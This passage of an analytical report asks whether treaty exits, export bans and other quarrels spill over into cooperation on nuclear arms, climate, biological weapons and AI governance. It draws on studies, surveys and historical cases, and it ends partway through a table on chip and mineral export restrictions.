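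The effect is small but long-lasting, and members' scores were still below their old level ten years later. The estimated size depends on the method. A more conventional statistical model in Schmidt's appendix gives a fall of only 2 to 3.4 per cent. Schmidt prefers the matched comparison because the conventional model can be biased when exits happen in different years, but the lower figures are a reason to treat the 7.9 per cent estimate with caution.

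The effect also varied widely around the average. Exits by major powers and exits from treaties with many members did more damage, while exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no statistically significant effect. The effect was weak in the 1960s and 1970s and strongest after the Soviet Union collapsed. The larger effect of prominent exits fits his argument about publicity, but he has no firm explanation for the change over time.

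Schmidt checked whether relations were already declining before the exit by rerunning the analysis with exit dates set two years too early, and found no significant fall. That makes a slow deterioration unlikely as the main explanation, though it cannot rule out a sudden political change in the year of the exit. The effect was about the same for states that changed leaders in the six years after leaving as for those that did not. Other governments seem to have held the exit against the country rather than its leader, which is the more worrying of the possibilities Brewster raised.

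### Did the damage reach other subjects?

To see how far the damage spread, Schmidt sorted treaties into two groups. The first, with 129 exits, contained economic and security treaties, because leaving one directly hurts the other members. The second, with 112 exits, contained environmental and human rights treaties, because the harm from leaving one is smaller or more widely shared. Some treaties belonged to both groups.

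After a state left a treaty in either group, the remaining members joined fewer treaties of the same kind with it. After exits from economic and security treaties, they also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with that state. The effect of environmental and human rights exits on economic and security treaties was weaker, and part of it seems to have begun before the exit. Schmidt plots these cross-area estimates on a graph but doesn't give figures in the text. The 7.9 per cent figure covers treaties of every kind, including those on the same subject as the abandoned one, so it doesn't measure the size of the spillover.

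The appendix also doesn't fully support Schmidt's claim in the main text that only exits from security and economic agreements spread to other areas. When he dropped the treaties that fell into both this group and the environmental and human rights group, 77 exits remained in the first and 60 in the second. The cross-area effects shrank, and exits from environmental and human rights treaties appeared to spread too, although some of that may again have started early. Schmidt's summary of the article makes a milder claim that fits his results better, that spillover increases with the material cost of the exit.

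Of the 222 exits, 121 were from economic treaties and only nine from security treaties, so the evidence on costly exits is nearly all about economic ones. This makes it useful for assessing the worry about hoarding, which is also an economic injury. But he put economic and security treaties in the same group, so if a country responded to an economic exit by avoiding an arms treaty, that would count as a response within the same area. The cross-area estimates show that economic quarrels spread to the environment and human rights, but they can't show whether such quarrels spread to arms control.

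Schmidt used the UN's subject labels to group treaties into four areas. None of them is health, and about a third of the treaties fell outside all four. His environmental group also includes treaties on outer space, energy and the sea. To test whether an economic breach makes countries less willing to join health agreements, researchers would have to sort the register again.

Because so few states left security treaties, Schmidt studied one case closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave the agreement on allied forces in NATO, the Western military alliance. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but to punish France, senior American and West German officials pushed for harder terms in talks about French troops in Germany. NATO members also began to join fewer treaties with France, relative to other countries.

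Outsiders reacted very differently. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. With France sidelined, the United States, the Soviet Union and others could conclude the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France did not join until 1992. Schmidt counts this among the opportunities that France's isolation created. The alliance quarrel did not prevent the most important nuclear agreement of the decade and may have made it slightly easier to reach. NATO members' treaty-making with France had returned to its earlier level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, so France recovered faster than the average state that leaves.

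### Why the bystanders matter

Schmidt's non-members are like country C in the earlier diesel example, which knew about the ban but lost nothing. Their behaviour stayed steady, which is evidence against the idea that a state has a single reputation in all its dealings.

This evidence counts less against the narrower kind of reputation that Downs and Jones describe. A country that never joined a fisheries treaty may have no stake in fisheries, and may learn nothing useful from seeing another state leave. The register also contains few open breaches. In 220 of the 222 cases, the leaving state followed the treaty's own rules on notice, and the register doesn't include states that cheat while remaining members. A lawful exit may be weak evidence that a state breaks its word. After exits by major powers, the raw averages for non-members also dipped slightly, which hints that bystanders sometimes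 react.

Some countries hurt by hoarding are in much the same position as the remaining members of a treaty that another state has left, because a promise to them was broken. When India stopped exporting vaccines, Bangladesh was still owed most of the doses it had bought. Countries that were merely outbid by rich buyers had no such agreement. Export bans also tend to end within months or a few years, while a state that leaves a treaty usually does not return. For most importers, the effect of a ban is therefore likely to be smaller than the one Schmidt found.

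Joining treaties is also an imperfect sign of cooperation. A country that ratifies a treaty with a hundred members takes on duties to all of them, and one unreliable member is seldom the deciding reason to stay out. Treaty records do not show whether members then report outbreaks, admit inspectors or pay their dues. Counting ratifications can therefore understate or overstate cooperation. South Africa reported the Omicron variant without any pandemic treaty, and a resentful government could ratify every health agreement and still withhold its virus samples.

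### What citizens expect after a breach

In autumn 2016 a political scientist ran matching surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans to find out how far a breach damages trust. Respondents read an invented story in which South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that independent monitors had confirmed that South Korea kept its promise. Others read that it had broken the promise by mistreating captured North Korean agents. In the story, the two countries were now considering a second treaty, to protect historical monuments in wartime. Americans who had read about the breach rated South Korea 23.3 percentage points less likely to keep the new treaty.

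In a further comparison, everyone had read about the breach and only the subject of the new treaty varied. Americans trusted South Korea 4.7 points more on a treaty about monuments than on one about prisoners, and another 10 points more on one that limited tariffs.

The breach damaged trust less on more distant issues, but it may still have done some damage there. No respondents judged the tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had kept its word, so the survey did not directly measure how much the breach lowered trust on trade. If Americans would have trusted a faithful South Korea equally on monuments and tariffs, the breach lowered their trust on tariffs by 23.3 − 10 = 13.3 points, more than half the drop on monuments. The drop on tariffs would be larger if they would have trusted a faithful South Korea more on tariffs than on monuments, and smaller if they would have trusted it less.

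The South Koreans were asked instead to guess what Americans would think. They expected Americans to be 5.9 points more trusting on monuments than on prisoners, but saw no significant difference between monuments and tariffs. They thought the breach would hurt their country about equally on every subject except prisoners, while the Americans actually drew distinctions. Citizens who overestimate the damage may press their government to keep its promises. The result may partly reflect South Korea's dependence on American protection, which gives its people an unusual reason to fear losing American trust. It may also depend on the breach being torture, which is a moral offence in a way that keeping diesel at home during a shortage is not.

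Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, tested spillover into trade in a November 2020 survey of 4,181 people in the United States and China. Her first experiment asked respondents about a trade agreement with another country. Americans who read that the country had broken earlier trade promises were about 30 per cent less supportive than those who read nothing about its record. Reading that it had kept its promises raised support by much less. Judgements of the country's trustworthiness accounted for around 60 per cent of the difference in support between a country that had broken its promises and one that had kept them among Americans, and around 40 per cent among Chinese respondents.

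In the second experiment, people chose one trade agreement from each pair of proposals. Each proposal described the partner's record of keeping promises in five areas, which a computer varied at random. If a record made no difference, proposals that listed it would win half the time.

| Area of the earlier promises | Americans: broken | Americans: kept | Chinese: broken | Chinese: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
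| Trade | 44% | 58% | 38% | 63% |
| Military affairs | 45% | 55% | 45% | 56% |
| Human rights | 45% | 54% | 45% | 56% |

Among Americans, the military record changed the choice by 10 points and the trade record by 14, so most of the effect carried over from one subject to the other. Among Chinese respondents, less than half of the effect carried over. Promises about the environment and culture made no significant difference to Americans and only a small difference to Chinese respondents.

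This is more spillover than the South Korean story produced, but the format encourages it. Respondents saw all five records side by side and had to pick a winner, whereas a trade minister may never think about a partner's human rights promises. The damage also spread from security into trade, while the worry about hoarding is that a trade breach will damage security cooperation. People may well refuse a trade deal to punish a military breach and still want arms inspections to continue after a trade breach, since inspections protect them too.

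How citizens want to respond to a broken agreement may also depend on what the agreement covered. *Individuals or Issues?* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2019) surveyed 1,851 Americans and 1,850 Germans about a partner country that either kept or broke an agreement in one of eight areas, including trade, refugees, the environment, torture, and nuclear and biological weapons, and asked whether their own country should do the same. Support for responding to a breach with a breach was higher for trade and foreign investment than for the other areas. The odds of choosing that response over a non-reciprocal one were about 65 per cent higher for trade than for torture.

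Reciprocity probably doesn't explain all of that gap. The survey's figures imply that respondents were also much readier to raise tariffs on a partner that had kept its word than to torture prisoners when the partner had refrained, perhaps because people mind tariffs less. The survey also limited each response to the area of the breach, so it can't show whether a voter who loses imports would want to stop cooperating on germ weapons. It does suggest that the public readily supports trade retaliation, which gives an angry government a popular alternative to damaging anything more important.

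All these surveys record what citizens think, but governments often act without consulting them. Few voters would notice if a health ministry stopped sending virus samples abroad. Public opinion matters more for a new treaty that a parliament must approve than for routine data exchange.

### Linked games in the laboratory

In *The effect of issue linkage on cooperation in bilateral conflicts*, Ert, Cohen-Amin and Dinar (2019) had pairs of people play two prisoner's dilemmas, which are games like the earlier one about exports. Some pairs played the games one after the other. Other pairs saw both at once and chose a combined plan, such as cooperating in the first and defecting in the second. According to the published data, partners stayed together for 30 periods.

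Linking the games produced more mutual cooperation and less mutual defection. When one player stood to gain more from the link than the other, cooperation fell in both versions, but linking still helped. This is encouraging for negotiators who want to combine issues, even between unequal countries. However, the experiment does not show what happens in an emergency, because it had no sudden shortage that made one game much more tempting to break. In the earlier model of fuel and outbreak agreements, such a shortage could cause a link to destroy an agreement that would have survived alone.

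Barrett and Dannenberg tested a harsher link, in which countries that pay for a global public good put tariffs on those that don't. A simple example shows why this is risky. Suppose there are five countries, each saves 3 points by not paying, and each side loses 2 points in a tariff war. A country that joins the paying group avoids a tariff war with each member but starts one with each country outside. If three others have joined, joining gains it 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 point. If only two have, it loses 3 points, because it avoids two tariff wars but starts two others, and still has to pay. Everyone joins if each expects at least three others to, and otherwise nobody does.

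In a laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. Under the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile. Groups tried linking more often under the first rule but then coordinated less successfully. They did better overall under the second, particularly when trade was worth little compared with the public good. An importer that reacts to a fuel ban by making its help on outbreaks conditional is acting much like the lone voter, because it can start the link by itself but cannot make others follow.

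Habits can also carry over between games without any threat or bargain. Jenna Bednar and colleagues had people play two different games side by side, and found that how people played one could depend on which game it was paired with. Timothy Cason and colleagues used two games in which a group does best when everyone makes a high effort. Everyone's earnings were limited by the group's lowest effort in the harder game and by its median effort in the easier one. Groups that had learned to cooperate in the easier game did better when they moved to the harder one, even if some of the players changed. Failure in the harder game did not damage play in the easier one.

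If states behaved like that, success would spread more readily than failure, and a collapsed fuel agreement would do little harm to an easier one on asteroid tracking. But these players had only failed to coordinate, and none had seen a partner withhold medicine they needed.

### Trade offers and old disputes

Historical negotiations give some support to the claim that linking issues helps states reach agreement. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied both failed and successful talks on European alliances between 1860 and 1945, because a list of signed treaties would leave out the offers that did not work. He compared talks in which a state offered trade benefits with similar talks without such an offer, and found that the offers made agreement considerably more likely. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, a University of Michigan dissertation on the same period, puts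 the increase at 36 percentage points.

The dissertation also covers *buffer states*, small countries caught between two recent enemies. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than those with other alliances, and their partners less often broke the terms for their own advantage. Trade may not be the cause, since states may have offered it to the partners they most wanted to keep. If trade does help hold military alliances together, an export ban between allies might weaken them, but the dissertation does not follow what happened when one ally cut off the other's supplies.

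A more recent study suggests that countries handle disputes over different subjects somewhat separately. In *Conflict Management as an Insular Strategy?*, Owsiak and Mitchell (2025) examined pairs of countries with at least two diplomatic disputes under way over land, rivers or the sea. How a pair had handled its river disputes influenced how it handled later river disputes, but had much less influence on how it handled disputes over territory. They suggest that each subject has its own specialists, who learn from one another and pay less attention to colleagues working on other subjects.

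Such specialists might also keep a dispute in one ministry from disrupting cooperation in another. Virologists who exchange flu data with a foreign laboratory may hardly notice that its government has banned diesel exports. But Owsiak and Mitchell studied the choice of method, such as negotiation or arbitration, and two governments that distrust each other in every dispute can still use different methods in different disputes. A head of government can also overrule the specialists, as when India suspended its water treaty.

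### What a test of export bans would take

A researcher could apply Schmidt's method to hoarding by comparing importers that lost supplies with similar importers that did not. This would require a large but feasible number of cases. In his average example, a country joins 14.7 treaties with a given partner over seven years, and an effect of 7.9 per cent would remove 1.16 of them. If the counts vary only by chance, their variance is also about 14.7. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, the researcher would need about 2 × 7.84 × 14.7 / 1.16², or 171 pairs of countries in each group, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two requirements. If an export ban did half as much damage as a treaty exit, each group would need nearly 700 pairs.

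About 30 countries restricted food exports in 2022, and each had many customers, so there are probably enough exporter-customer pairs. But pairs that share an exporter or an emergency are not independent, so more are needed. Seven years have not yet passed since those bans or the fuel bans of 2026.

Even a well-run test would give all treaties equal weight. A resentful country would get the same score for avoiding a minor tourism agreement as for staying out of the Pandemic Agreement. This is a particular problem for the hostage-taking that Eyal described, which may affect only one kind of cooperation. Indonesia's refusal to send flu samples in 2007 would barely have changed an average of this kind, and would not have appeared in a treaty register at all.

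## Have quarrels over other matters halted work on nuclear weapons, climate and biological threats?

Governments can also stop cooperating without leaving a treaty, by cancelling meetings or turning inspectors away. They have done so several times over quarrels unrelated to the risk under discussion. In the best-documented cases, the quarrel was political or military, and none began because one state withheld scarce goods from another.

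| What set off the quarrel | Kind of dispute | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| American politician's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Political | US–China climate and military talks | Climate 3 months, military 17 to 25 months |
| American arms for Taiwan | Security | US–China nuclear talks | No formal round since November 2023 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | War | Inspections and data under New START | Until the treaty expired in 2026 |
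| The same invasion | War | Arctic Council work with Russia | About 2 years |
| Russian claims about laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | War | Part of a text on biological weapons | Never restored |
| Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Military | Start of talks on limiting missiles | About 15 months |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | War | Ratification of the SALT II arms treaty | For good, though both sides broadly kept its limits until 1986 |

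### China's suspension of talks in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China, which claims the island, responded three days later with eight countermeasures. It cancelled a call between regional military commanders, a regular meeting of defence officials and talks on avoiding incidents at sea, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance, cross-border crime and drugs, according to a translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute.

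The climate talks resumed after 101 days, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November. The military channels took much longer to reopen. A Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States in February 2023 damaged relations again, and the two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. Defence officials met in January 2024, the maritime talks followed in April, and the regional commanders spoke in September, 25 months after China had cancelled their call.

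China was selective and did not touch most of its trade with the United States, which reached a record of about $690 billion in goods that year. Its climate policy at home also continued, so three months without talks probably made little difference to emissions. The loss of the military channels is more worrying, because they exist to stop a collision between ships or aircraft from becoming a war, and it was partly luck that no such collision happened.

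Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2026, officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

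### How New START ended

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It also let each side make up to 18 inspections a year and required them to exchange data about their forces. Cooperation under the treaty stopped in stages:

- In March 2020 both sides paused inspections because of COVID-19.
- In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases.
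- In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia promised to respect the warhead limit and to keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. The United States then withheld its own data in response.
- On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired.

The first of these steps, the pause in inspections, is the only one in which a supply or health emergency interrupted nuclear arms control. It resembles Eyal's first mechanism, in which an overloaded state lets other work lapse, and neither government resented it. But the pause made Russia's later refusal easier, because Russia only had to keep inspectors out rather than expel them. By the time the treaty expired, there had been no inspections for almost six years.

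After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States also broke off a separate dialogue on nuclear stability in which the two countries had met three times, according to the Arms Control Association.

The treaty would have expired in February 2026 even without the war, because it allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. The war did reduce the chance of a successor treaty. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China had reason to refuse, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks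 on nuclear risks*, 2026). That disagreement is about nuclear weapons themselves and would have been hard to settle even without quarrels over Ukraine or Taiwan.

The United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Six months later, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

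On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said that their statement contained no ambitious goals (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The Arms Control Association noted that Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals. The omission may mean that China is now more willing to negotiate, or only that Xi was being polite as the host.

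### Climate talks after the invasion of Ukraine

The invasion did disrupt some climate forums, as Eyal suggested. In March 2022 seven of the eight members of the Arctic Council, which coordinates research on the region, stopped working with the eighth, Russia. They resumed projects without Russia that June, and Russian experts rejoined working-group meetings online in early 2024. Meanwhile, Western scientists lost access to field stations in Siberia, which matter because Russia has more permafrost than any other country and thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases. At the end of August 2022, G20 climate ministers failed to agree on a joint statement, partly because they disagreed about how to describe the war.

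The main United Nations climate negotiations continued. In November 2022 governments, including Russia's, agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change, which poorer states had sought for decades. A year later they agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. Russia inconvenienced the organisers in 2023 by refusing to let any European Union member host the 2024 summit, which delayed the choice of Azerbaijan until the last moment.

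The gas shortage had a more direct effect. Germany and other countries brought coal plants back into use to save gas, which set back climate policy for a time. They needed the electricity, and would have done the same if an earthquake had cut off the gas.

### What Cold War enemies agreed on

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. It later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States supplied money and staff. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the main campaign from 1967. Neither government stopped supporting the work over the Vietnam War or the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, less than five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

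Both countries gained from this. They had eliminated smallpox at home but had to keep vaccinating in case a traveller brought it back, which cost the United States about $150 million a year in the late 1960s. Neither had to give away anything of military value. Soviet factories could make enough vaccine to send doses abroad without causing a shortage at home, which donors in early 2021 could not do.

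The Soviet Union cooperated openly but could not be trusted on related matters. It kept a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that bans such weapons, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Former officials of the programme later said that smallpox was one of those agents.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to new agreements within a year. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to encode, send and translate, and at the worst moments the two leaders had resorted to public radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The crisis also revived talks on a test ban, which had begun in 1958. In August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.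 It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

This is good evidence for the rival hypothesis that crises bring states together, but only for crises that expose the danger in question. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both just seen how a nuclear war might begin. A government that loses its diesel imports learns about its fuel supplier, but it doesn't learn about the danger of nuclear war.

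The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better test of whether quarrels over other matters halt nuclear cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while they were at odds over the Vietnam War. When they signed it on 1 July 1968, more than 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam, fighting an army that the Soviet Union was arming. Both governments still wanted to stop other countries, above all West Germany, from acquiring nuclear weapons. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbour at Haiphong, where Soviet ships were unloading. Soviet leaders received him in Moscow two weeks later, and the two sides signed their first agreements limiting missiles and missile defences.

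Quarrels over other matters have delayed work on nuclear weapons. President Johnson was about to announce talks on nuclear missiles when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. He called off the announcement, and the talks began under Nixon in November 1969.

The US response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan comes closest to testing whether export restrictions disrupt nuclear arms control. In January 1980 President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Both decisions were responses to the invasion, so the embargo did not cause the delay. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986, even though the United States had restricted grain sales. The test is imperfect because the embargo was meant as punishment, not as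 a response to a shortage. Carter also allowed the 8 million tonnes a year guaranteed under an earlier agreement, and the Soviet Union bought much of the rest from Argentina.

### Did development needs bring down the biological weapons talks?

Eyal argued in October 2022 that urgent development needs had recently caused talks on the Biological Weapons Convention to collapse. He cited an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, with the biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif, who was describing negotiations that failed in 2001. He cannot have meant the 2022 review conference, which opened a month after he wrote.

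The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. It now has 189 parties, and none has used its withdrawal clause, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Article X asks members to share equipment, materials and scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. Developing countries say that richer ones break this promise through export controls, especially those of the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western governments that restricts sales of technology useful for making weapons. The supplier countries reply that a tank for growing vaccine can also grow anthrax.

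In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a verification system. Yassif described several reasons why they failed. Developing countries wanted financial help and looser export controls, which others thought would spread the means to make weapons. Some governments wanted to define violations by a list of germs and quantities, which would have made anything off the list look permitted. Others wanted surprise inspections to need approval from the UN Security Council, whose permanent members could veto them. Western governments also disagreed among themselves, and in 2001 the United States abandoned the talks.

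Development demands were therefore one obstacle among at least four. They also lacked the urgency that Eyal's mechanism requires, since a country can wait years for a biotechnology industry but not for flood relief. Yassif took much of her account from Kenneth Ward, an American negotiator, and acknowledged that his view was Western.

At the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, development demands were easier to meet than before. Developing countries wanted a body to promote cooperation under Article X, with a database to match requests for help with offers and a voluntary fund. The United States had previously opposed such a body but now accepted it. In late 2021, it had also proposed a process that might lead back to verification (Mackby and Katakam 2023, *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*). Iran, Cuba and others still complained that sanctions were denying them vaccines,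 materials and equipment. Iran also opposed a scientific advisory board that had support from every region.

Russia caused the most visible break. It accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which both countries denied, and that November the Security Council had rejected its request for an investigation. Russia wanted the conference's final document to mention the allegations. On the last day the president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether governments could accept the 14-page review of the convention's articles, and Russia said it could not, according to CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Because decisions need consensus, Bencini dropped the whole review.

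The conference did not collapse, however. It set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification returned to the agenda for the first time in 21 years. Mackby and Katakam think COVID-19 helped, because governments had seen how much damage a disease could do. Some delegations nevertheless insisted on removing every mention of the pandemic from the text.

After four years, delegations to the working group have agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement on each paragraph lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

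Most delegations support the draft. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Export controls remain one of the hardest subjects, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because importers want fewer refusals and exporters want to keep the right to refuse. Russia has also used procedure to block discussion, and its objections reduced the annual meeting of December 2025 to a single day with no substantive discussion (CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025)).

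Development demands still slow the work because negotiators have linked them to everything else. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation, and delegates have made the paragraphs on the two bodies match. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would be better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance two bodies against each other. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Eyal's claim. A long-standing demand for technology has helped delay stronger controls on biological weapons for three decades, but no sudden need caused the talks to collapse.

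### Looking for a break caused by hoarding

The complaints by Iran and Cuba come closest to a dispute over scarcity. In talks on a catastrophic risk, both said that other states were keeping vaccines and equipment from them. But they blamed sanctions, which suppliers had imposed for political reasons and would have kept even if the goods had been plentiful. Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples in 2007 remains the clearest case of a state withholding help against a catastrophic risk because it feared going without vaccines.

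The fuel shortage of 2026 did not stop the presidents of China, Russia and the United States from meeting in Shenzhen, though China and Russia had banned fuel exports and Trump had threatened to. In a single statement, the three promised to discuss nuclear risks and announced plans to produce more petroleum products. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted oil to flow through the Strait of Hormuz (The Brandon Sun). The shortage may have given them another reason to meet. But these were states that restricted fuel or threatened to, and Bangladesh and the Philippines, which ran short, have no nuclear talks to abandon.

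This absence of cases is only partly reassuring. China published a numbered list of what it was suspending because it wanted Washington to notice. If a health ministry began answering foreign requests more slowly after a vaccine shortage, it would not announce the change, and historians would have trouble detecting it.

### What governments suspend first

In quarrels over other matters, China and Russia stopped or obstructed meetings and inspections on catastrophic risks early, but kept the underlying commitments much longer. China cut off military and climate talks within three days of Nancy Pelosi's arrival in Taiwan, but left trade alone. Russia blocked inspections under New START six months before it suspended the treaty, then promised to observe the warhead limit and keep giving notice of missile launches. It also obstructed meetings on biological weapons but stayed in the Biological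 Weapons Convention.

One explanation is that a government loses little by suspending talks. No factory closes, few voters notice, and the government can resume them whenever it likes. Suppose that China would lose 5 points and the United States 6 if China cut off some trade, while China would lose half a point and the United States 2 if China cancelled a round of talks. For each point China lost, the United States would lose 1.2 from the trade restrictions but 4 from the cancelled talks. A government that wants to show anger would therefore cancel talks, especially if the other side values them more. Consistent with this, American officials had long been keener than Chinese ones on regular military contacts.

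Others conclude from the Cold War that shared danger protects cooperation. Rivals eradicated smallpox, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and kept to an unratified treaty because each would have been worse off otherwise. Brewster similarly argues that a sensible government does not retaliate by suspending agreements it needs the offender to stay in. But shared danger protects cooperation only if each government believes the danger threatens it too. The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox and, according to its former officials, also turned the virus into a weapon, presumably because it expected others to suffer from it.

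The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since the first accounts for what governments suspend and the second for what they keep. If both are right, a quarrel does more harm where states have only talks than where they already have binding limits, which can outlast the talks. New START's warhead limit, for example, lasted for three years after Russia suspended its participation. China and the United States had no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, so when China stopped the talks, no limits remained in force between them.

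## Do fights over chips, minerals and computing power weaken the governance of AI?

Disputes over chips and minerals have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. In November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But the two governments have so far made only agreements that require them to give up little, so nobody knows whether a more demanding one would survive such a dispute.

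Most of these disputes also have little to do with shortage. The United States withholds its best chips mainly to keep China behind, and China has restricted minerals mainly to gain bargaining power. China's helium ban of July 2026 is the clearest case of a government withholding an input to AI because its own supply was short.

### Who controls the inputs

Companies train the strongest AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips working together for months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Because this whole supply chain uses American designs, software and parts, the US government can restrict chips that never enter the United States.

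China's strength is in materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and precision machinery, and produces nearly all of its gallium, which goes into radar, power electronics and some specialised chips. Other countries have both in the ground, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Chipmakers also need helium, and about a third of the world's supply comes from Qatar, according to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026).

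Data centres need a lot of electricity, which is one reason companies have planned some of the biggest in the Persian Gulf. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Ignited a Geoeconomic Firestorm*, called the strikes the first military attacks on commercial data centres and argued that American companies should not rely on the Gulf to train or run their models.

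Computing power differs from the other inputs because a company can rent it from abroad. A Chinese developer can train a model on American chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China.

### Denial, coercion and shortage

*Strategic denial* means withholding a good to keep a rival weak. It can look just like emergency hoarding, because in both cases a government stops a shipment and cites security. Heerman and Wessel separate the two motives but note that one restriction can serve both. Other restrictions, like the 1973 oil embargo, are coercive, and the government means to lift them once it gets a concession.

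A supplier trying to deny a rival restricts sales to particular buyers for as long as the rivalry lasts, whereas one facing a shortage usually cuts off all buyers and has reason to resume sales when stocks recover.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Was the supplier short? | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth quotas, 2010 | All foreign buyers | No, though China cited conservation | Helping its own industry |
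| China's reported halt in rare-earth shipments, 2010 | Japan | No | Coercion |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | Mainly China | At times, but that was not the reason | Denial |
| China's gallium and germanium licences, 2023 | All foreign buyers | No | Coercion |
| China's gallium ban, 2024 | United States | No | Retaliation |
| China's rare-earth licences, 2025 | All foreign buyers | No | Coercion |
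| US rule on older AI chips, January 2026 | China | Partly | Denial, with American buyers served first |
| China's helium ban, July 2026 | All foreign buyers | Yes | Shortage |

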